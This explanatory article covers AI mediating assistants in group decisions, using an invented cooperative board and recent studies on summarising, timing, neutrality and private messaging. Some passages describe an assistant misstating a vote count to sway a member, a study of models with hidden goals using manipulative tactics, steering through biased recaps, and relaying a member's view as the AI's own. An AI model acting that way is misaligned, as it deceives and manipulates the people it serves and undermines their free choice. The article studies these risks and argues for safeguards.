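# AI assistants in group decisions: summarising positions, detecting contradictions and calming disputes without steering the result

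## What a mediating assistant does and what neutrality means

A mediating assistant is an AI system that takes part in a group's discussion to help it decide, but has no vote. It reads what the members write and sometimes contributes a recap, a question to someone who has gone quiet, or a draft that everyone might sign. One such system, the Habermas Machine, drafts group statements from members' written opinions. Others take part in live chats, as in a charity allocation study by Parisi and colleagues (2026).

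Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, put one such facilitator into 462 text conversations in which groups of three discussed policy, divided real money or picked a charity. After each message, the system decided whether to speak or stay silent. It took about a quarter fewer turns than earlier facilitators with hand-written instructions for each task, and members reported less friction and anger. In the charity task, Liu and colleagues counted a success when all three people agreed. A group can agree on any charity, so a high success rate doesn't show whether the facilitator influenced the choice.

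### The cooperative's £60,000

Ana, Ben, Chen, Dita and Emre are the board of an invented housing cooperative with 24 flats. They have £60,000 to spend. A new roof costs £55,000, a new lift £60,000 and insulation £40,000, so they can afford only one of the three. A roofer has also offered to repair just the worst section of the roof for £20,000. The board debates the options for a week in a group chat that includes a mediating assistant.

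| Member | Wants | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Roof | Water comes into two top-floor flats, and a surveyor gives the roof two more winters |
| Ben | Lift | It breaks down most months, and Mrs Hall on the fourth floor cannot manage the stairs |
| Chen | Insulation | Every household would save about £150 a year on heating |
| Dita | Insulation | It is the cheapest option and leaves £20,000 in the bank |
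| Emre | Roof, with £10,000 kept in reserve | A worse leak would mean an emergency levy, and some households already pay late |

On Tuesday Ana posts a long message about the surveyor's report, mentioning near the end that loft insulation under a leaking roof gets wet and stops working. On Wednesday Chen posts a spreadsheet of heating costs, and Ben replies: "You'd keep Mrs Hall prisoner up there to save a few quid on gas." The assistant posts a recap on Thursday. On Friday Dita says she now backs the roof because of Ana's point about wet insulation. This is a revision, an openly announced change of mind that replaces what she said before. The roof now has three supporters, and insulation and the lift have one each.

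### Four jobs

The assistant can do four jobs for this board: calming disputes, summarising positions, flagging contradictions and drift, and proposing compromises. They are listed from least to most influence over the decision. This order is a judgement based on how much the assistant adds to the discussion that no member raised.

Of the three tasks, calming disputes adds the least content to the discussion. After Ben's message, the assistant might ask him to restate his objection without the accusation. This is a process intervention, a message about how the group is deciding that recommends no option. It is harmless only if the restated objection keeps Ben's point that Mrs Hall cannot leave her flat when the lift fails.

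The assistant's summary determines what busy members will read. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word and writes by repeating that prediction. It therefore writes the summary afresh instead of copying passages from the chat, so it can change what members said as well as leave things out. For example, "Mrs Hall cannot manage the stairs" can become "Ben raised accessibility concerns", which is true but much easier to vote against. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a language model can handle so many kinds of input precisely because it follows no fixed rules, which also makes its output hard to predict and account for.

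Flagging goes further, because it singles out one person by name. Drift is a gradual, unannounced departure from an earlier commitment or from the question. A contradiction is a pair of statements, both still maintained, that cannot both be true or both be carried out. Emre, for example, wants a £55,000 roof, which would leave £5,000, but he also wants to keep £10,000. If the assistant points this out, it helps Emre but reduces support for the roof. If it points out Emre's mistake but not a similar one of Chen's, it has taken a side.

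A compromise is a proposal under which each side gives up something and prefers the result to no agreement. An assistant that suggests one is adding its own proposal to the discussion. It might suggest the £20,000 repair plus insulation, a combination nobody on the board had put forward. This package would cost exactly £60,000 and empty the fund, which Emre opposes, and it would give Ben nothing, so it may not count as a compromise.

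Steering is usually harder to notice in a recap than in a proposal. Everyone can recognise a proposal and vote it down, but a recap with one sentence missing passes without comment. A designer who reserves all the safeguards for proposals therefore leaves them out of recaps, where they are needed more.

### What human mediators owe the parties

Human mediators have argued for decades about how far they may go. *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) places them on a grid, with one axis running from a narrow definition of the problem (who owes what) to a broad one (what the parties need), and the other from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator asks questions, helps people understand each other and keeps her opinion of the case to herself. An evaluative mediator says whose case is stronger, or what a court would probably do, and may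 press for a particular settlement. In the cooperative's board dispute, a facilitative mediator would ask Ben what he would need before he could live with another year of the old lift, while an evaluative one would tell him that the case for the roof is stronger.

Critics replied in *Mapping Mediation* (1998) that evaluation by a neutral should not be called mediation, though they granted that mixed processes can be useful. Riskin later replaced the terms "facilitative" and "evaluative" with "elicitive" and "directive" in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). The newer terms suit an assistant better, since it can strongly influence a group through its choice of questions without giving an opinion.

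Mediators' codes of conduct rest on two duties, respecting the parties' self-determination and being impartial. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), approved by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, define self-determination as a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices about both process and outcome. They define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". Mediators must also avoid conduct that looks partial, must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact, and must withdraw if they cannot stay impartial. Software is unlikely to detect when it should withdraw, so the board needs a way to switch it off.

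Under the *Model Standards*, a mediator may not undermine self-determination to raise the settlement rate, and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. A developer who trains an assistant to maximise agreement creates a similar incentive. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, names over-optimising for agreement as a risk of mediation by AI alone. He asks that the AI stay facilitative, that people ratify the result with a right of veto, and that participants can contest how a summary represents them. The *Model Standards* also require the parties' consent before a mediator takes on an additional role in the same dispute. By analogy, an assistant that the board invited to take notes should ask before it starts proposing deals.

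Newer guidance covers the use of AI by human mediators. The UK Civil Mediation Council's *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026), a consultation draft, limits digital tools to cases where their purpose and scope are clear, and expects participants to have consented. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) include a sample statement for disclosing such use. Neither document settles what an AI acting as the mediator would owe the parties, so the older duties are still the best starting point.

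### Three things people mean by neutrality

Codes of conduct now rarely use the word "neutrality". According to the chapter *Mediator impartiality* (2016), the word is too ambiguous, because someone who questions a mediator's neutrality may mean that she favoured one party or that she had her own interest in the outcome. An assistant complicates this further because it restates what everybody said, so three meanings of neutrality need to be separated.

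- Equal treatment of people. Every member gets the same invitations to speak, the same courtesy and the same rules. The *European Code of Conduct for Mediators* asks for this when it commits mediators to serve all parties equally "with respect to the process of mediation".
- Equal fidelity to positions. A position is what a participant wants or believes on the question, together with the reasons given. The assistant renders each one as accurately and as fully as the others.
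- No effect on the outcome. The group decides what it would have decided without the assistant.

Political philosophers have dealt with some of the same questions in asking whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes neutrality of intentions, of effects and of treatment. Neutrality of intentions is too weak a standard. A government might give the majority's church a special status purely to strengthen its own authority, with no view about whether the religion is true, and most people would still call that partisan. An assistant that gives the largest camp the most space purely to finish the meeting sooner is partisan in the same way.

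Patten argues that neutrality of effects has the opposite problem, because almost no policy satisfies it. In his example, any group may book a public field for the team sport of its choice. This rule treats softball players and cricketers equally, but it benefits softball players more because there are too few cricketers for a game.

The board has the same problem on Thursday. The recap accurately reports Ana's remark that insulation under a leaking roof gets wet. Dita had missed the remark when she skimmed the long message on Tuesday. After reading the recap she changes sides, which gives the roof a majority. Reporting Ana's position accurately has therefore changed the outcome. Leaving the remark out would have misreported Ana and helped Chen, because Dita would not have changed sides.

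Equal treatment can also conflict with fidelity. If the assistant gives everyone two sentences, Ana loses a step of her argument and Emre gets padding. Identical invitations to Emre, who posts once all week, and Ben, who posts daily, would also leave their participation unequal. The Civil Mediation Council wants mediators to take proportionate steps against power imbalances that threaten the fairness of a mediation, which may mean helping one person more than another. Giving Emre more help is defensible, but Ben will notice. *Future directions in neutrality research* (Szejda Fehrenbach and Ebesu Hubbard, 2014) reviewed the literature on mediator neutrality and identified two things that might lead parties to see a mediator as neutral: symmetry, meaning equal treatment, and transparency, meaning that the mediator explains what she does. It also found that researchers had mostly neglected the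 parties' own perspective, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis. Still, an assistant that gives Emre extra help to participate has good reason to explain why.

Defining neutrality as "no effect" also requires choosing what to compare the result with. Without the assistant, the board might have followed whoever posted most. With a human chair, it might have reached a different decision. Neither is obviously the decision the group "really" wanted, and there would be no reason to use an assistant that changed nothing.

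It is more sensible to ask only that the assistant not steer. An assistant steers when it changes what the group decides, rather than new reasons or information from the members doing so. Dita's view changed because of a reason Ana gave, which the assistant only passed on. If the recap had included Ana's best reason but left out Ben's, the same change of mind would be much more suspect. Fidelity should therefore be the strictest standard. Equal treatment can be the default, with exceptions that the assistant announces.

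### Manipulation, persuasion and accident

Some steering is manipulation, which here means influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgment. This definition simplifies an ongoing dispute. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, groups most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits deception well but fits poorly with nagging and guilt trips, which the victim almost always notices. Secrecy is therefore a warning sign of manipulation, but influence can be manipulative without it.

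*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence while being open about one's goals, so that it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. If the assistant told Emre that the roof is the best choice because of the surveyor's report, it would be persuading him. That isn't manipulative, but it is outside a facilitative assistant's job. If it told him on Wednesday that most of the board already backed the roof, when only two of five members did, it would be manipulating him.

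Steering can also be unintended. Suppose the model tends to give more room to arguments with numbers in them. Every recap then includes Chen's £150 a year and Ana's two winters in full, while Mrs Hall gets only a clause. This weakens the case for the lift, even though every sentence is true.

Intention matters less to Ben than to the person who has to fix the system, but it does matter morally. A recap has to put somebody first, but that doesn't justify every choice of order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but Jones is still not entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Putting Ana first because she posted first is like the unavoidable bumping, whereas a developer who puts her first because they think the roof should win is doing what Jones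 did.

Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation in experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance or health. A control group only read information cards, and the others discussed the question one to one with a model that pursued a hidden goal. Its instructions either told it to use manipulative tactics or gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. The study did not test groups, but it still suggests that reading an assistant's messages is not enough to certify it. A transcript can show that the assistant misled Emre about the count, but not how much that influenced him, and with the shrinking of Mrs Hall there may be no single message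 to object to.

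## Setting the assistant's role, audience and timing

Before the cooperative's board opens its chat, somebody has to configure the assistant. They decide whether it comments on the roof, the lift and the insulation or only on the discussion, and whether it may post a member's view as its own. They also decide what triggers its messages, who sees them, and how much members know about this setup. Most of these choices go into the prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives together with the conversation.

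### Process or substance

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) contrasts process interventions with content interventions, in which a facilitator contributes a judgement, a recommendation or new information. A process-only assistant suits the board because every argument then comes from a member, and the others can question that member about it. The drawback is that the assistant won't mention things that could help, such as an insulation grant that nobody on the board has heard of.

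An assistant can easily cross the line by accident. "Has anyone thought about repairing just the worst section?" looks like a process question, but it introduces the £20,000 repair as an option. An assistant crosses the line more openly when it plays devil's advocate. It argues against whatever the group is about to choose, to slow down a hasty agreement, and usually has to argue for something else. If the board is leaning towards the roof, the assistant can argue for insulation or for the lift, and either choice helps one camp.

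### The hidden profile task

Two recent experiments on whether an assistant improves group decisions use a hidden profile task. A group has to pick the best of several options, but the researchers give some facts to everyone and others to only one or a few members. The group can reliably find the best option only if members share the facts that others lack.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to choose a new professor from three candidates. Each candidate had ten ratings, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that nobody else had. The table shows how many exceptional ratings each member could see.

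| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and A comes out best only when all the ratings are considered together. Groups often miss the best option because they discuss facts everyone already has, because they stop looking once they have an early favourite, or because quiet members do not share what they know. The board could have a similar problem. If only Emre knows how many households pay late, the others cannot weigh the risk of an emergency levy until he posts the number.

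### An assistant that improved decisions

Córdova's team ran the task with 138 groups of strangers, who chatted by text for at least five minutes and then voted. A third of the groups had no assistant, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and a third had a private assistant for each member.

The software looked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, it had OpenAI's GPT-5 score three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment:

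- A summary scored higher when several topics were running in parallel or people were repeating themselves.
- A nudge scored higher when somebody had not written anything in the last eight to ten lines.
- A devil's advocate message scored higher when everyone agreed quickly and nobody objected.

A similar intervention in the last few messages lowered the score. If the highest of the three scores was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of under 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the software discarded the draft and started again with the longer transcript.

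Without an assistant, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate. With one, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the figure was the same for private and public assistants. The odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high with an assistant (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28). If about a third of groups choose correctly unaided, that interval corresponds to between 36% and 75% choosing correctly with an assistant. There is probably an effect, but its size is too uncertain to plan around.

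### A larger experiment that found no improvement

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups. Each group had five decision-makers, who had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. Each group got either no help, an opening message urging them to share information, a facilitator recruited from the same pool, or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

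GPT-4o got people to share more information. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned an average of 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of groups without help. But 23% of groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that got the opening message. These differences in how often groups chose the best city could easily be due to chance.

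Missing facts do not fully explain the failure. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Each member's own information had favoured the same inferior city, and a group's choice was much more strongly associated with what it said about that city than with what it said about the best one. Members seem to have kept judging new facts by their first impressions, and a facilitator that only collects facts does little to correct this.

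### Why the results differ

The two assistants differ in many ways, but so do the two tasks, and the tasks may matter more.

Nobody began the city task with the right answer, but one of the three members in the hiring task did. Those three disagreed from the start, so an assistant only had to keep the disagreement going long enough for the ratings to be shared. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their task would have been harder if everyone had started with the same wrong favourite.

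The hiring task also had a rule for adding up the facts. The assistant's summaries listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, so a complete and accurate summary would show the winner. GPT-4o had instructions to keep score too, but its groups had no rule for weighing friendly residents against high humidity.

The prompts also differed. The assistant that wrote to the whole group in the hiring task did not know the ratings, but its prompt listed which kinds of rating each member held privately, so it could nudge the person who knew about a candidate's teaching. GPT-4o had no such list, and few real groups could write one.

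The two teams also scored groups differently. Córdova's team counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A, while Alsobay's team went by the majority. The assistants in the hiring task made unanimous votes much more likely, which by itself would raise the number of correct groups. There is some sign that this happened. In 11 groups with an assistant, no member had seen enough by the end to prefer A over both rivals, yet six of these groups voted unanimously for A. Without an assistant, only one of eight such groups did. These numbers are tiny, but pooling information cannot be the whole explanation.

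Any of the differences between the assistants could have contributed as well. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o. It spoke when a score triggered it instead of every 90 seconds, its messages were shorter than GPT-4o's average of 79 words, and it challenged early agreement, which GPT-4o had no instructions to do. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so it is too early to credit the devil's advocate or the trigger.

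Like the hiring groups, the board's members disagree from the start. But they can't determine by counting ratings whether a dry top floor matters more than Mrs Hall's freedom to leave her flat. Córdova's team leave open whether their kind of assistant helps when there is no correct answer. The hope of better decisions is therefore a poor reason for the board to adopt an assistant, although wanting to hear from Emre might be a good one.

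### When to speak

A fixed schedule is simple and predictable, but it doesn't respond to what is happening in the chat. Some people who had GPT-4o as a facilitator complained that it repeated itself, disrupted the conversation or made them feel rushed. A trigger avoids some of these problems because the assistant speaks only when it has a reason to.

A low trigger threshold produces more unwanted messages, while a high one makes the assistant miss more chances to help. Do, Kong and colleagues (2023) conclude in *To Err is AI* that the right balance depends on the effect the designer wants. For the board, it should also depend on the assistant's job. An unnecessary recap takes five people a minute to read, but an unnecessary devil's advocate message can reopen an agreement that took them a week to reach.

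The number 70 means little outside the hiring experiment. The prompt there described scores of 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so the threshold roughly meant "speak only if the need is strong". But the scores are a model's estimates, and another model may score differently. Córdova's team checked their threshold on pilot conversations. The board could run its assistant silently over last month's chat and have members mark which of its messages they would have welcomed.

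Sending only the highest-scoring intervention causes a separate problem. Suppose that on Friday, after Dita switches to the roof, the evaluator scores a nudge to Emre at 78 and a devil's advocate message at 84. Both pass the threshold of 70, but only the second is sent, so the board gets an argument for insulation while Emre stays silent. Separate thresholds, with a rule that invitations come before challenges, would prevent this.

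Even with a sensible threshold, the model must still judge when to speak, and models tend to speak too soon. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just finished a group chat to write messages that an AI could have contributed, 384 in total, and to mark where each belonged. They then replayed the chats turn by turn to 15 models. The models picked a turn that at least one participant considered ideal for only 19.0% of the messages. In 46.4% of cases they spoke before any participant would have found the message acceptable, and they were almost never too late. Outsiders given the same task did only a little better, at 23.7% and 39.7%, so part of the difficulty is that nobody can see where a conversation is heading. But the models also reasoned poorly about timing. In the reasoning that the researchers could inspect, 92.8% of the justifications for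 speaking were that the message was relevant, and hardly any addressed whether to wait. The messages tested were factual contributions. Models may time recaps or nudges better, but a designer shouldn't count on it.

One remedy is to tell the model to hold back. The standard prompt in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), the charity allocation study by Parisi and colleagues, tells it to speak rarely, wait a few messages after each contribution, and stay silent if unsure.

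A facilitator can also learn restraint from past conversations. GUIDE, the facilitator that Liu and colleagues built, follows 53 plain-language rules that language models wrote from scratch. One model drew lessons from transcripts of earlier conversations and participants' feedback, and another turned the lessons into rules. A judging model then compared what the facilitator would do at a given moment under the new and old rules, and the system dropped rules that repeatedly did harm or that the facilitator never used. When tested on conversations GUIDE had not learned from, the judge preferred its choices to those made with hand-written prompts 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half.

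The rules about holding back did especially well. For instance, GUIDE stays silent during rapid exchanges and waits when one member has just asked another a question. When it speaks, it tends to ask one person a single question. It also avoids proposing numbers for the group to fill in or adjust, which could anchor the decision.

Because GUIDE holds back, it sometimes lets a hasty agreement pass that the judge would have questioned. The judge also looked at one moment at a time, so it could not detect when a facilitator had been silent for too long overall. The live comparison was not randomised. Liu and colleagues ran GUIDE in a later study with new participants, who expected less of an AI facilitator from the start.

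There is a good argument for posting the board's recap on a fixed schedule. If the assistant had chosen when to post the recap that changed Dita's mind, Chen could reasonably ask why it spoke just then. Always posting the recap on Thursday at six removes that choice, and in a week-long chat it is unlikely to make anyone feel rushed.

### Private and public messages

Private and public assistants did equally well in the hiring experiment, but they seem to have worked differently. Groups with a public assistant revealed an average of 2.3 private ratings for the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without an assistant. With private assistants, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, but these groups repeated facts that everyone already had about half as often.

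Participants rated the public assistant higher on all eight questions about it, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. Some participants with a private assistant disliked that it gave each member different messages. These ratings don't prove that the discussion was fairer, because people can feel included when participation is no more equal than before. But the complaint about different messages is serious for a mediator. The private devil's advocate was instructed to argue for a rival candidate using facts its own member held, so three people could receive three different arguments and be unable to compare them. If the board's assistant did this, Ben could not check what it was telling Dita about the lift.

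However, public messages can embarrass people. GPT-4o often addressed members of its groups by name, and while some found this helpful, one felt "singled out". Besides messaging someone privately, an assistant can pass its prompt through another member of the group. Do, Kong and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, and participants found it less intrusive and less embarrassing than hearing from the agent directly. In the cooperative, the assistant might suggest to Ana that she ask Emre about the reserve. That would be kinder to Emre, but it would let Ana, who wants the roof, decide how to word the question.

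Private messaging by assistants is becoming an ordinary product feature. Microsoft's *Send and receive targeted messages in group conversations* describes a developer preview that lets agents in a group chat send messages only one member can see. A reasonable rule for the board is that private messages may invite someone to take part but may not discuss the options. If all five members see the invitation's wording in advance, nobody needs to wonder what the others are receiving.

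### Speaking for a member

Some people stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking. An assistant could protect them by posting their view as if it were its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried this with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups had to promote a team leader and choose a contractor. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed the seniors would decide on a bonus for the junior.

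Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view every eight turns. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted under its own name. The seniors knew an AI was taking part but didn't know the junior could message it privately.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
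|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling able to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

With the relay, juniors wrote more text (about 709 characters, against 578 without AI) but did not send more messages, and the difference in text length was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt less safe and less satisfied. The interviews suggest a reason. Seniors found it easy to ignore an AI, as one said. This did not hurt the junior when the AI had made up the counterargument, but when it relayed hers, she watched the group dismiss her idea and could not defend it as her own. She also had to wait for the AI's next turn before her point appeared.

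Each half had only 12 juniors, all playing a role for about an hour and a half, so the exact averages deserve little weight. The group decisions are harder to dismiss. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that they matched the seniors' preference in about 80% of cases, with and without AI. Counterarguments made the juniors happier with the process, but most decisions still went against them. Lee and colleagues think a relay might still be worth having where people could lose their jobs for speaking up.

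Presenting a member's objection as the assistant's own is also dishonest towards the rest of the group. The seniors thought they were reading a machine's objection when they were sometimes reading a colleague's. The mediator's duty not to misrepresent material facts arguably rules this out, since who holds an objection is often material. On a board of five neighbours, the others would probably guess whose objection it was, since everyone knows who cares about Mrs Hall. If a member wants help with wording, the assistant can draft something for her to edit and post herself.

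The counterarguments in this experiment were more like gentle questions than rebuttals. The researchers suggest asking, before a vote, which risk grows if the group picks the leading option and how the group will manage it. Such a question slows the group down without promoting a rival option, so the board can get most of the benefit of a devil's advocate.

### What members are told

Telling people that an AI will help with a discussion can make them less willing to take part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to an AI and the other three to a human. When a task was assigned to the AI, people were less interested in taking part, by 0.30 points, and rated the quality of the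 discussion 0.29 points lower. These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation.

People who expected AI to benefit society, or who saw little risk in it, reacted to the AI much as they did to a human, so the average penalty came from everyone else. People preferred to leave some tasks, including summarising, to humans, but did not mind an AI checking facts. Designers, however, tend to see summaries as the safest job to automate.

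The respondents were imagining an AI, and their objection may soften with experience. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which people who had discussed issues with an AI moderator rated the quality as highly as people who had a human moderator. But the ratings came only from people who took part, so they would exclude anyone the AI had put off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that most people have to decide whether to join before they have that experience.

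Hiding the assistant would avoid the penalty, but members could not then consent to its use. For a small board, the more practical worry is that one sceptical member will go quiet. If Ben stops posting because he distrusts the assistant, the lift loses its only advocate, and the assistant's presence alone has changed the outcome. The board should ask each member separately beforehand whether they accept the assistant, and be willing to do without it if someone refuses.

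People who agree to have an AI present will want more than a notice that it is there. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants wanted to know how the developers had built the system and tested it for bias. One feared that it would "change my words", and another wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts. The board can meet most of these requests by publishing the prompt and linking each line of a recap to the message it summarises.

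### A role specification for the board

The numbers below are starting points for a chat that lasts a week. The experiments lasted minutes, so their intervals would not carry over.

| Choice | The board's setting |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Recaps, invitations to silent members, requests to rephrase a personal attack, and questions about apparent contradictions |
| Substance | Does not recommend or rank options. Suggests a compromise only if the board votes to ask for one |
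| Audience | Writes to all five members. Only invitations and requests to rephrase may be private, in wording that everyone has approved in advance |
| Voice | Posts as "Assistant" and names the member whose view it reports. Never presents a member's view as its own |
| Recap | Thursday at 18:00, and whenever a member asks for one |
| Invitation | One message to anyone who has not posted for 48 hours. The same rule applies to all |
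| Challenge | One question before any vote, whichever option is ahead: "What could go wrong if we choose this, and how would we deal with it?" |
| Other unrequested messages | At most one a day, after the chat has been quiet for 30 minutes. If in doubt, none |
| Length | Under 75 words, except for recaps |
| What members know | A pinned post gives the name of the model, the full prompt, what the system stores and how the board tested it. Each line of a recap links to the original message |
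| Consent | All five agree before the assistant joins. If anyone refuses, the board takes its own notes |
| Off switch | Any member can pause the assistant at any time, without giving a reason |
| Changes | A new job or a new prompt needs the agreement of all five, and never takes effect between the last recap and a vote |

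## Summarising what each person said

A summary of a group discussion can be unfair to a member in two ways. Inclusion bias is a systematic tendency to leave out some people's contributions. Misrepresentation is stating someone's position wrongly or attributing to them a position they did not take. Checking a summary for false statements can catch misrepresentation but not inclusion bias.

### The procedure

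The method below splits summarising a chat into four steps instead of asking a model to summarise the whole chat at once. The first three steps adapt the method that *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) uses for debates in the European Parliament. The fourth step is an addition for small groups.

1. Extract. The model reads one contribution at a time and fills in a form with the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it, any proposal, and two or three quotations. It sees nothing else while doing so, which means that a long message cannot crowd out a short one.
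2. Group by theme. The model collects all the issues and summarises them, then does the same for the positions, the arguments and the proposals. Every item should keep its speaker's name and quotation.
3. Write. The model turns the grouped material into a recap with attribution, which links each statement to the person who made it and to the words they used.
4. Confirm. Each speaker sees their own entry and can correct it before the group sees anything.

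In a chat, it makes sense to read each member's messages in order and treat them as a single contribution, so that a revision such as Dita's replaces the earlier view.

Models sometimes invent quotations, but an ordinary program can check whether a quotation appears word for word in the chat. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) used such a check in *Evaluation-as-Search*, a study of meeting assistants at Microsoft. The check won't catch a genuine quotation that leaves out a condition the speaker attached, such as a clause beginning with "unless".

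### Rebuilding each speaker from the summary

Cunningham's team needed a new test of whether a summary is fair to everyone in it, because the usual scores compare the whole summary with the whole debate. One of them, BERTScore, matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other and averages how close the matches are. If a summary swaps two people's opinions, almost every word still has a close match, so the score can stay high.

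Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with three invented speakers. John wants to spend more on doughnuts for the office, Paul thinks that is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

In their reconstruction test, the researchers give a second model only the summary and a speaker's name, and have it fill in the form for that speaker. They then compare the rebuilt form with what the speaker actually said, and average the results over all speakers. If the summary has put John's opinion under Paul's name, the form rebuilt for Paul will be a poor match for what he said.

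| Summary of the doughnut debate | Whole-summary score | Speaker-by-speaker score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The ordinary score barely changes with the swap, and it ranks the swapped summary above a fair paraphrase. The speaker-by-speaker score ranks the two correctly, but the results are uncomfortably close, at 0.56 for the paraphrase and 0.50 for the swapped summary. A low score may only mean that the summary used different words.

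That is tolerable when comparing averages over hundreds of summaries, but a board of five should skip the score and read the rebuilt entries. Someone can paste the recap into a different model, ask it what Ben wants and why, and compare the answer with Ben's messages. If the answer doesn't mention Mrs Hall, the recap left her out.

The test also depends on the second model extracting information from the summary correctly. Three experts checked its extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. Using other models for this step gave similar scores.

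### Whom the parliamentary summaries left out

Cunningham's team applied the test to 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, a period for which official English translations exist. Five models summarised each debate in four ways: in one step, in one step with an instruction to give all speakers equal attention, by extracting each speech separately (one-level hierarchical summarising), and by extracting and then grouping (two-level). Each model used both the original languages and the English translation, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

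When a model summarised a debate in one step, how well it covered each speaker depended heavily on when they had spoken. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 covered early speakers best. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had only a mild bias related to speaking order.

The instruction to give everyone equal attention had no significant effect on this bias in any model. With GPT-5, it seems to have lowered everyone's scores. The published regression coefficients imply that the score of a speaker halfway through a debate fell from about 0.42 to 0.28.

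Two-level summarising reduced the order bias in all five models. The next table shows scores for the first, middle and last speakers in three of those models, estimated from the same coefficients.

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-level | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
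| GPT-5, two-level | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, one step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, two-level | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The gap between speakers narrows partly because the summaries get worse for those who were summarised well before. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speaker gains about as much as the first speaker loses. After the change, Phi-4 summarises all the speakers equally poorly. Choosing a better model helped the middle speaker more than choosing a better method did.

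The language gap was smaller than the order gap but harder to remove. The summaries represented English speakers more faithfully than speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, a measure used to estimate how much text in each language the models had learned from. Neither two-level summarising nor working from the official translations reliably helped. The translations may be part of the problem, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. The scoring software also handles small languages less well, so some of the gap may come from the measurement.

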